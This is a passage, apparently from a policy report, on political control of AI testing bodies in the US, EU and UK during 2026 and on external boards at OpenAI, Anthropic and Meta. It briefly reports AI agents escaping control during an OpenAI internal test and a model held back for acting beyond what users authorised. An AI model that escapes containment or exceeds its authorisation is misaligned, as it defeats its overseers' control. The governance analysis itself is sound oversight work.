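| Average time in post | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| Average budget of the programmes | $411 million | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
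| Average score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

Appointees ran larger programmes, which may be harder to manage, so Lewis controlled for each programme's size and type, the kind of bureau that ran it and the politics of its creation. Programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. This gap is noticeable but not enormous, roughly the difference between the 90th and the 95th percentile.

Experience in the bureau and time in the job were associated with higher scores, but education and private-sector management experience were not. This fits Gailmard and Patty's view that the most useful knowledge is specific to the agency. It also suggests that an appointee who knew the agency and stayed for several years might do as well as a career official.

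The gap in scores may have other causes, since managers were not assigned to programmes at random and some appointees may have wanted their programmes to fail. To check for such sabotage, Lewis left out programmes created when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, which Republican appointees had most reason to dislike, and the gap grew. The administration was also grading its own appointees, but any favouritism would probably have raised their scores. A more serious doubt is that the gap was no longer statistically significant when Lewis used the five broad grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", instead of the numerical scores.

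The scores also leave out responsiveness to voters, which politicians value. A career official could score very well for efficiently running a programme in a direction the voters had just rejected.

The type of appointee seems to matter too. In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2012) found that, among 1,016 programmes, those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than others. Teams that mix appointees and career officials may do better than teams of either alone. Lewis cites a study of American state governments in which the most accurate economic forecasts came from agencies that paired an appointed director with career staff, or a career director with staff whom politicians could dismiss.

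### Why officials mostly work

Elected politicians and their appointees can watch very little of what officials do each day. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates studied why officials do their jobs anyway, using surveys of federal employees, a study of social workers, and notes from observers who accompanied police officers on patrol. They found that officials mostly worked hard, mainly because they cared about the work and their colleagues did too. Supervisors had much less influence.

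This evidence is weakened by the fact that employees may exaggerate their diligence in a survey, and a police officer may behave better with an observer in the car. But police work is about as hard to supervise as any government job, so it is a strong test of whether people work only when a superior is watching.

If Brehm and Gates are right, politicians influence an agency more by deciding whom it hires than by checking on staff afterwards. Their finding also implies that people who work hard because they believe in an agency's purpose may work less, leave or quietly obstruct when a new government reverses it. A minister can dismiss them but will lose their knowledge.

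### The case for strong political control

Elections have to change what governments do. If voters choose a party that promised stricter or lighter regulation and officials carry on as before, the vote has not changed regulation. Voters can remove a minister but not a career official, and a minister who has no power over an agency can fairly say that its failures are not his fault. Voters then have nobody to hold responsible.

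Officials are not neutral either. Gailmard and Patty cite surveys in which career officials, even late in Reagan's presidency, were well to the left of the 2007 Congress. Such views matter most on questions that expertise does not settle. An engineer can estimate how many deaths a safety rule would prevent and what it would cost, but has no special authority to say whether preventing those deaths is worth the cost. The people who would bear the risk or pay the bill have a claim to decide that through their representatives.

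Political control can also correct an agency whose career officials have adopted the companies' views. A new head with no ties to the agency can replace its managers, reopen old cases and defend the change in public. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that appointees have a vital political role that most career executives would not enjoy. A career official who publicly defended one party's most contested policies would later struggle to serve the other party.

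Supporters of political control argue that it need not reduce expertise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* uses the Steamboat Inspection Service as an example against critics of the Trump administration's civil service changes. In the 19th century, politicians filled the Post Office with thousands of loyalists but took it for granted that an expert should run steamboat inspection. One service is weak evidence, and its failures were unusually visible. Everyone knew something had gone wrong when a boiler exploded, so politicians had more reason to care about competence than they do where failures stay hidden for years.

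### The case for insulation

A politician who controls everything his officials do will hear little that he dislikes. Suppose a minister has promised to approve a product, and an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If reporting this doubt could end the official's career, he will probably wait until he is nearly certain. The minister then learns of the danger later than he would have wished, perhaps after the approval. Protecting officials from dismissal benefits the minister in this case, because they can report their doubts in time for him to act on them.

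The second advantage is continuity. Lewis's figures imply that a three-year investigation would usually outlast an appointed bureau chief but not a career one. Each new chief has to learn the case and may change its direction, so a company can gain by delaying until a new one arrives. Brookings' *Amateur Government* (1996) criticizes each American administration for filling most of its top posts from outside the government because it mistakenly assumes it can trust only its own appointees.

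Insulating officials from politicians also makes a regulator's threats and promises more believable. Politicians often get the benefits of lenient regulation, such as investment and jobs, before the next election, while an accident may come years later under somebody else. Companies know this, so they will take a penalty more seriously if the official who imposes it cannot lose his job for doing so. Politicians may not choose to provide this protection. *Civil Service and Patronage in Bureaucracies* argues that worries about re-election can lead them to prefer officials who work for the politicians in power, even though good government needs a good civil service.

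Politicians already protect some programme chiefs by giving them fixed terms. In Lewis's study, programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between career managers and appointees. Only 7 per cent of the programmes had such chiefs, and those programmes may have differed in other ways, so the result does not prove that fixed terms improve management. But it is evidence against the idea that agencies perform well only when a president can dismiss their leaders at will.

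The strongest arguments for political control and for civil service independence concern different decisions. Voters have a good claim to decide, through a minister, how much risk to accept for how much benefit, but they gain nothing when the minister also decides what a safety test found. A law could require the minister to set the safety standard in public, and protect the officials who report whether a product meets it. Both could still cheat easily, because officials can influence the results by choosing the tests, and the minister can cut the testing team's budget even if he cannot change its findings.

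## Political control of the American, European and British AI bodies

Officials who find that a model is dangerous can publish the finding, report it to someone with the power to act, or refuse permission themselves. Premise 4 depends on whether their political superiors let them do any of this. During 2026 the Trump administration gave staff at CAISI, the American testing centre, less and less freedom to do so.

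### CAISSI's year

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then called CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that he was removed because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account from the Commerce Department and unnamed sources, in which Burns was still completing his paperwork when the department decided not to appoint him.

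The quarrel with Anthropic is a more likely explanation than a worry about conflicts of interest. That worry would have been reasonable, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models, but the department could have kept Burns away from those tests, and it presumably knew where he had worked when it hired him. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

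Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. The agreements may well have continued, but outsiders could no longer read about them there.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) calls it his second administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance. The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), one of those agencies, decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

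A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the centre's reports help outside researchers and had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The halt was still in place in November, according to the Associated Press.

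Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason, though a department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

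On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

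The force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Clayton had argued against a pause in AI development the month before. He might still agree to delay one dangerous model, and he has experience running a regulator as chair of the SEC. But a CAISSI official who wanted to delay a release would have to persuade people whose main instruction is to stay ahead.

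On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that three senior CAISSI officials would work at the White House under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress cannot easily examine an informal arrangement, because no published order specifies who may instruct the staff or change their findings. The Associated Press quotes critics who fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, but it gives no example of this.

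### How the government restricted Mythos and Fable

In the second week of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because they could be used in cyberattacks. Export controls normally limit what a company may send abroad, but Anthropic took both models offline. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, call the government's move unprecedented.

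Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how people outside CAISI shaped the response. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although his department does not oversee AI testing. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

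Transformer calls the decision the outcome of a war of influence and argues that Lutnick mattered less than his signature suggests. It cites Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom were from CAISI. Fall received a briefing on the model and held technical meetings the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

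The government lifted the controls after about two weeks. The White House had also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and dropped that restriction within weeks. It lifted both restrictions through informal negotiation, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the two decisions.

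There is some evidence that CAISI had more influence than this. Mitchell's *SCOOP* quotes Anthropic's statement that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the tests may have helped to end the restrictions, even though they did little to start them. But Anthropic had an incentive to quote the most favourable part, and the public learned CAISI's view from Anthropic because the centre's own reports were on hold.

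The episode partly supports the case for oversight, because the American government restricted a leading developer's models within days. The AI Office had not done this by December, even though it had a statute to act under. But a restriction makes developers safer only if they know what would have prevented it. A developer watching these events would have learned to stay on good terms with the Treasury secretary, but would have learned very little about which tests to run.

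### The defence of presidential control

Testers who work near the president can warn him directly, and the Associated Press notes that closeness might also bring CAISSI more prominence and money. This is plausible because Kratsios, one of the two officials due to supervise the centre's senior staff, told a House hearing in July that it could use more resources, according to FedScoop. A White House official told The Information, the news site behind the October report, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the testers, which is easy to believe given the June quarrels.

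The argument that elected leaders should decide how much risk to accept is stronger. Keeping a powerful model off the market may protect the public from cyberattacks, but it also costs users and investors money and might help a foreign rival. Some evidence also has to stay secret, because a full account of how a model broke into a power company's computers would help anyone trying to repeat the attack.

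These are good reasons for the president to make the final decision, but much weaker reasons for him to decide whether the public may know what a test found. Budd accepts in the letter that the NSA has an important role in national security, but still asks for CAISI's research to be published where possible. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, says in the Associated Press' report that treating model safety as a security matter can push aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, which are much harder to justify keeping secret.

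### American rules on dismissing officials

Two legal changes in June 2026 made it easier for a president to dismiss officials who disagree with him. On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The government can now dismiss people in these posts without giving a reason, and they cannot appeal. It could already dismiss about 4,000 political appointees this way, so the order tripled the total, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

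The administration had expected to move about 50,000 posts into Schedule Policy/Career. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that 97 per cent of those it moved are at the top grade of the general pay scale or above. They include programme managers, writers of regulations and policy advisers. A senior official said there were no plans to add more, but the administration has not ruled it out.

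Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office and now a member of the Super Intelligence Force, argues that the change improves accountability, because voters elect the president and senior officials who shape policy must be willing to carry out his directives. He told reporters that there would be no loyalty tests and that whistleblowers would keep their protections. The main federal employees' union replied that people who can lose their jobs at any time will be afraid to report abuses, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Both could be right, since the risk of being fired can keep an official quiet even without loyalty tests.

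The order took effect despite lawsuits from Democracy Forward and Protect Democracy, which were still challenging the new category in separate federal courts in June. Its exact scope was also in dispute, and Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported in July that the administration had published too little for outsiders to determine it. The list includes some posts that deal with AI. Most of CAISI's specialists test models and do not write policy, so the order probably covers few of them, but it could well cover the managers who decide what to do with their results. Existing law had not protected Burns in April either.

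The other change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter that the legal limit on a president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional. The 1914 law that created the commission allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in Humphrey's Executor. The case followed Trump's dismissal of the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his priorities.

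Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials exercise the president's power and must therefore answer to him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution's text and long practice let Congress restrict the reasons for removal, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The 1935 ruling survives only as an exception for agencies that exercise no executive power, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

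This means that if an AI regulator enforces rules, the president can remove its head at any time, even if Congress sets a seven-year term. Lewis found that programmes whose chiefs had fixed terms scored unusually well, but a fixed term would no longer reliably protect the head of a new federal AI agency. A centre that only tested models and published the results might claim the exception, though a court could easily decide that testing for the government is executive work too. The case concerned the heads of agencies, so Congress has more room to protect the career staff beneath them. The case also does not affect state regulators such as New York's.

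### The AI Office and trade with Washington

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so no national government can give the office orders. But the Commission, not the office's staff, decides whether to fine a company or withdraw a model, and it also negotiates trade with the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

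The Commission's handling of Google shows how the two jobs can conflict. In September 2025 it fined the company €2.95 billion over its advertising business. Press reports said that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up the decision for several days, and after the announcement Trump threatened a trade investigation. The fine went ahead, so pressure from Washington does not always prevent enforcement. But the delay came from inside the Commission, and an AI Office official's recommendation would also have to go through the Commission.

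The Commission also wants the developers' help. In September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow the pace of AI development, according to Mondaq. The office sent questions to two of them the following month. Regulators can cooperate with companies and still enforce rules against them, as they do in banking, but a commissioner who needs a company's cooperation may prefer to warn it rather than fine it.

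The EU AI Office's best protection against political control is the role the law gives outsiders. The scientific panel can raise an alert about a model, and a dated alert from independent experts would be awkward for a commissioner to ignore. Companies can challenge fines in court, so the Commission has to give reasons for imposing one. It is much harder to make the Commission explain a decision not to fine. The office's contract staff may also feel vulnerable to pressure because their contracts come up for renewal.

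### AISI and its ministers

AISI has much the same close ties to its government that CAISI's defenders recommend. In summer 2026 Transformer reported that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work. In Transformer's view, it has more influence across government than CAISI has.

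Unlike CAISI, Britain's AISI still publishes, and its publications include an account of its own failure to monitor the July tests. A testing body can therefore be close to political leaders and still publish, and the American halt in publishing looks more like a choice than a consequence of doing security work.

British ministers could make the same choice. AISI has no basis in statute, so they could replace its leaders, change its remit or stop its reports without asking Parliament. In February 2025, without needing a vote in Parliament, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That may have been a sensible use of a small staff.

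In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a law to give AISI a statutory basis and a stronger role. Mondaq reports that the committee called the existing rules "patchy and confused" and also wants an independent body to oversee AI. OpenAI has said that AISI should be central to any new British system. The government has hinted at an AI bill for some time but had not published a consultation when the committee reported.

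The details of such a law would matter more than its existence. A statute that merely described AISI's present work would make it harder to abolish, but ministers could still tell it to keep quiet. Parliament could instead require the institute to publish its findings. It could also limit the grounds for removing the director, since the American ruling does not apply in Britain. Separating AISI from the new oversight body might make developers more willing to help AISI's testers, who would then have no say over penalties, though developers would know that the oversight body read the testers' reports.

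### American proposals and the new Congress

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, five times what the bill provides. He offered an amendment for that sum, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

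The bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work with more security. It also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave its parent institute and gain new powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience of national security work. But the secretary of another department would also have his own interests, and the president could dismiss him as easily as the commerce secretary.

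In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart called for a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that regulation through presidential deals is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. An agency with its own statute would have to follow published procedures, which would make it harder for a president to change a result quietly. But the agency would take years to build, and its wide remit could draw staff away from frontier models.

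A statute can also make it harder for a government to block a dangerous model. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports, and critics doubted that any government would ever meet its conditions for blocking a model. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

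The bill to codify CAISI will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours slowing AI development, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. By his count, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. They would need 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans to override a veto. A modest bill might get that much support, but strict rules on developers probably would not while Trump opposes them.

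Wiblin therefore suggests putting money for CAISSI into a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence or government funding bills. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, has said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million. The new Congress could attach a duty to publish to this funding, which would do more for the staff's independence than funding alone. It could also question developers' employees under oath, and the Senate could hold up nominees for AI posts. Members of Congress could ask CAISSI's testers at a hearing what they found in June, though the White House might try to stop the testers from answering.

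### Publishing, escalating and refusing

By December 2026, premise 4 looked weak for CAISSI, whose staff had lost the ability to publish and could not be sure that ministers would listen. It held for AISI, but only because ministers wanted it to. It had not been properly tested for the AI Office, which had not yet faced a decision that would damage the Commission's relations with Washington.

| Body | Can staff publish findings? | Whom can they warn? | Who can stop a model? |
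|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Not from June to at least November 2026 | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| AI Office | With the Commission's approval | The responsible commissioner; the scientific panel can also raise an alert | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| AISI | Yes, while ministers allow it | Ministers and the prime minister | Nobody at AISI |

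A legal duty to publish takes the least power away from elected leaders. If CAISI had to release a summary of each test within 30 days, the president could still approve the model, but he would know that the public could read the results. The law could let a minister remove passages that would help an attacker, if he disclosed the removal and gave the full text to a legislative committee. Leaders would lose some control over the timing of publication, and an alarming report might embarrass them during a negotiation.

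Giving officials a right to warn the legislature directly is somewhat riskier, because they could use it to fight a minister over policy. A law could reduce this risk by allowing warnings only about test results, attempts to change them and refusals of access. But a duty to notify Congress would also have helped Budd, who learned from a newspaper that CAISI's reports had stopped and would have known sooner.

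Letting staff refuse a release takes the most power from elected leaders, because it lets unelected people decide how much risk is worth accepting. A minister could still make the final decision if the law allowed ministers to overrule a refusal in writing, with published reasons. In the United States, the president could also keep dismissing agency heads until he found one who would approve the release. That would override the refusal, but it would be clear who had made the decision, unlike in the bargaining of June 2026.

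## What external boards can and cannot control

Premise 5 is that outside boards and private auditors can fill the gaps that public staff leave. An external board is a small, usually part-time group outside a company's management that has some formal power over it. Examples include company directors who do not work for the company, and the trustees and review panels that some AI developers have set up.

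Some boards can dismiss managers. The threat of dismissal affects every decision those managers make, but dismissal is usually too drastic a response to one badly run test. Other boards can veto particular decisions, such as the release of a model. A veto is easier to use, provided the board learns of the decision in time. Advisory boards can only make recommendations, so they depend on publicity or on managers who want to listen.

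### Why managers may tell a strict board less

A company's board usually advises and monitors the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, show that these two jobs conflict. If the chief executive shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also gives the board grounds to overrule him. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he has more reason to keep things from it. A board friendly to management can therefore be the better choice.

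Suppose a chief executive who cares only about profit has a doubtful test result for a model he wants to release. The board's advice on fixing the problem would be worth €10 million, and a veto would cost €30 million. A friendly board that knew the result would veto the release 20 per cent of the time, at an average cost of €6 million. That is less than the advice is worth, so he tells the board, and it stops one doubtful release in five. A strict board would veto the release half the time, at an average cost of €15 million, so he doesn't tell the board, and it stops none.

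The strict board does better if its own staff can find results that he withholds. If he tells the board, he loses €5 million on average, because a possible veto costs him €15 million and the board's advice is worth €10 million to him. If he stays silent and the staff find a third of withheld results, he loses the same amount on average. He will therefore tell the board if its staff find more than a third, and the board will then stop half of the doubtful releases. If the board also punishes concealment with a further €35 million loss, its staff need to find only a little over 10 per cent.

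American companies that had to add independent directors in the early 2000s generally became more transparent to investors, so managers do not always respond to such directors by hiding more. But accounting rules limit what a manager can hide about earnings, and there are no equally settled rules for reporting what an AI model can do.

### When outside directors help

The effect of outside directors is as hard to measure as that of inspectors, because struggling companies may appoint more outside directors. In their survey of the research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that many studies of boards describe a combination of how companies select directors and what the directors then do.

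Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, addressed this by studying companies that were required to have independent directors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the audit committees of listed American companies to consist entirely of independent directors, and the main stock exchanges then required an independent majority on the whole board. Some companies already met these standards, and others had to change their boards.

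These details come from a 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas), and the published figures may differ. The sample covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, and 36 per cent of them had not met the Act's standard in 2000. The researchers assumed that a company was hard for an outsider to learn about if few stock market analysts followed it, if analysts' forecasts missed its actual earnings by a wide margin, or if analysts disagreed with each other.

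On average, adding outside directors made no difference. Where information was easy to obtain, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outsiders raised the yearly return on assets by 1.6 percentage points and the ratio of the company's market value to its assets by 11 per cent. Where information was hard to obtain, the same increase lowered the return by 2.2 percentage points and the ratio by 17.8 per cent. The published version reports the same pattern.

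Information about frontier models is hard to obtain, so this finding is a reason not to assume that outsiders added to an AI developer's board can oversee it effectively. The study's figures do not apply directly to safety, however, because it measured profit and would count a board that gave up profit to make a model safer as a failure. Analysts' forecasts also reveal little about safety, since analysts may predict a company's earnings accurately without knowing what its AI agents have been doing.

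Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016), in *Death by Committee?*, found that the same reforms led boards to hand more work to committees made up entirely of independent directors, which may have reduced communication between those directors and the insiders. The companies' average market value relative to assets fell by 4.1 per cent after the reforms. Many other things changed in those years, so the committees may not have caused the fall. Still, the finding suggests that an AI developer's safety committee with no insiders could be independent but badly informed.

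### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's six directors still controlled the company that built ChatGPT. Three worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without asking shareholders, staff or a court. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat.

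| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Sutskever and the three outsiders dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks fail and the board appoints another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Late that night Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. |
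| Monday 20 November | More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigns. Sutskever and Murati sign it too. |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose their seats, and D'Angelo stays on with two new directors. |

The dismissal was lawful. The board failed because it had almost nothing to support its legal power.

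OpenAI's board had no investigators of its own and depended on executives for evidence. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, and that many of the screenshots in it came from Murati. This written case was largely secondhand, and the board did not show it to the staff or the public. When it announced Altman's removal, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees asked for examples but got none that satisfied them.

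The board also hadn't secured the support of anyone whose help it would need. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, learned of Altman's firing just before the public did. The employees mostly trusted Altman, and they had money at stake because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Once Microsoft offered them jobs, the board could keep Altman out of OpenAI but could not stop the staff from rebuilding it at Microsoft, where the board had no power.

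The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer. The directors hurried because they feared that Altman would organise against them if he found out. The following days suggest they were right, although more preparation would probably have served them better than more secrecy.

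WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The case is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board ordered a safety measure. People who threaten to resign over the loss of a popular chief executive may well accept a month's delay to a model.

### The safety committee and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, police the use of charitable assets and could have gone to court to stop the change.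 They let it go ahead on several conditions:

- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and see its information on safety.
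- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, Kolter included, who are not also directors of the company.

This is a better design than the one that failed in 2023. The committee can block a model's release without firing anyone, so the staff have less reason to revolt. It also has potential allies in the two attorneys general, who can sue OpenAI if the company breaks its promises.

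The last condition reveals a weakness, though, because all but two directors would be on both sides of any dispute between the foundation and the company. The committee also has only a few part-time members. Its power to halt a release does not help when agents escape during training or an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Its wider power to require safety measures might cover such cases, if it heard about them early enough.

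### Anthropic's trustees and Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Meta's Oversight Board has ruled since January 2021 on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It is the best-known attempt by a technology company to bind itself to an outside panel, though it does not oversee AI development.

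| Body | What it can compel | What it can see | Who appoints and pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Safety measures, including a halt to a release | Safety information; its chair can attend company board meetings | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A change of directors, for a share of seats that rises in stages to a majority | Notice of certain major decisions | Trustees choose their successors after consulting Anthropic; no separate endowment is known |
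| Meta's Oversight Board | The removal or return of individual posts | Meta's answers to its questions | Meta picked the first co-chairs and endowed a trust that pays the costs |

Anthropic's trustees influence releases only indirectly, by choosing directors, who oversee the managers. If the trustees learned on Monday that Anthropic would release a dangerous model on Friday, they could call the directors they elected, but they could not forbid the release themselves, and replacing a director would probably take too long. Their power is better suited to responding to gradual changes, such as a board slowly losing interest in safety.

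A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, which is reasonable because trustees can make serious mistakes too. But it makes the trustees least secure when they resist something nearly all the investors want.

Meta's board shows that a formal ruling can achieve little without the facts. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. The board upheld the suspension but told Facebook to replace the indefinite ban with a definite penalty, and Facebook set a two-year suspension. Meta must reply to the board's recommendations on general policy but need not follow them. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board complained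 afterwards that the company had acted hastily.

The Oversight Board's strength is its funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so the board can employ full-time staff to research cases, and Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Neither developer is known to have given its safety body similar funding. The Oversight Board has the most secure funding of the three bodies, but it has power over the smallest decisions.

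### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back several models and training runs in 2026, and these bodies should have acted then. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. That month OpenAI also decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised.

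Jain is part of management. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safety committee ordered the decision, approved it or learned of it afterwards. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, and in November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

The committee may be effective even though it is not known to have vetoed anything. Managers may withdraw a model when they expect a veto, in which case a powerful committee would rarely need to issue one. But managers may also have acted because of the summer's headlines, or because customers would have complained about a model that exceeded its instructions. A dated record of what the committee had asked for would help to separate these explanations, as it would for a regulator's inspections.

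No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trustees took part in the company's decision to halt some security tests in August. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but Meta's Oversight Board has no authority over model releases.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised four layers of checks: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to confirm that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. Under the full wording, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House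 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories took on no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called the promises "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the companies have not agreed on a single testing method. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, each company did agree to hire its auditor by 31 December and to aim for its board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

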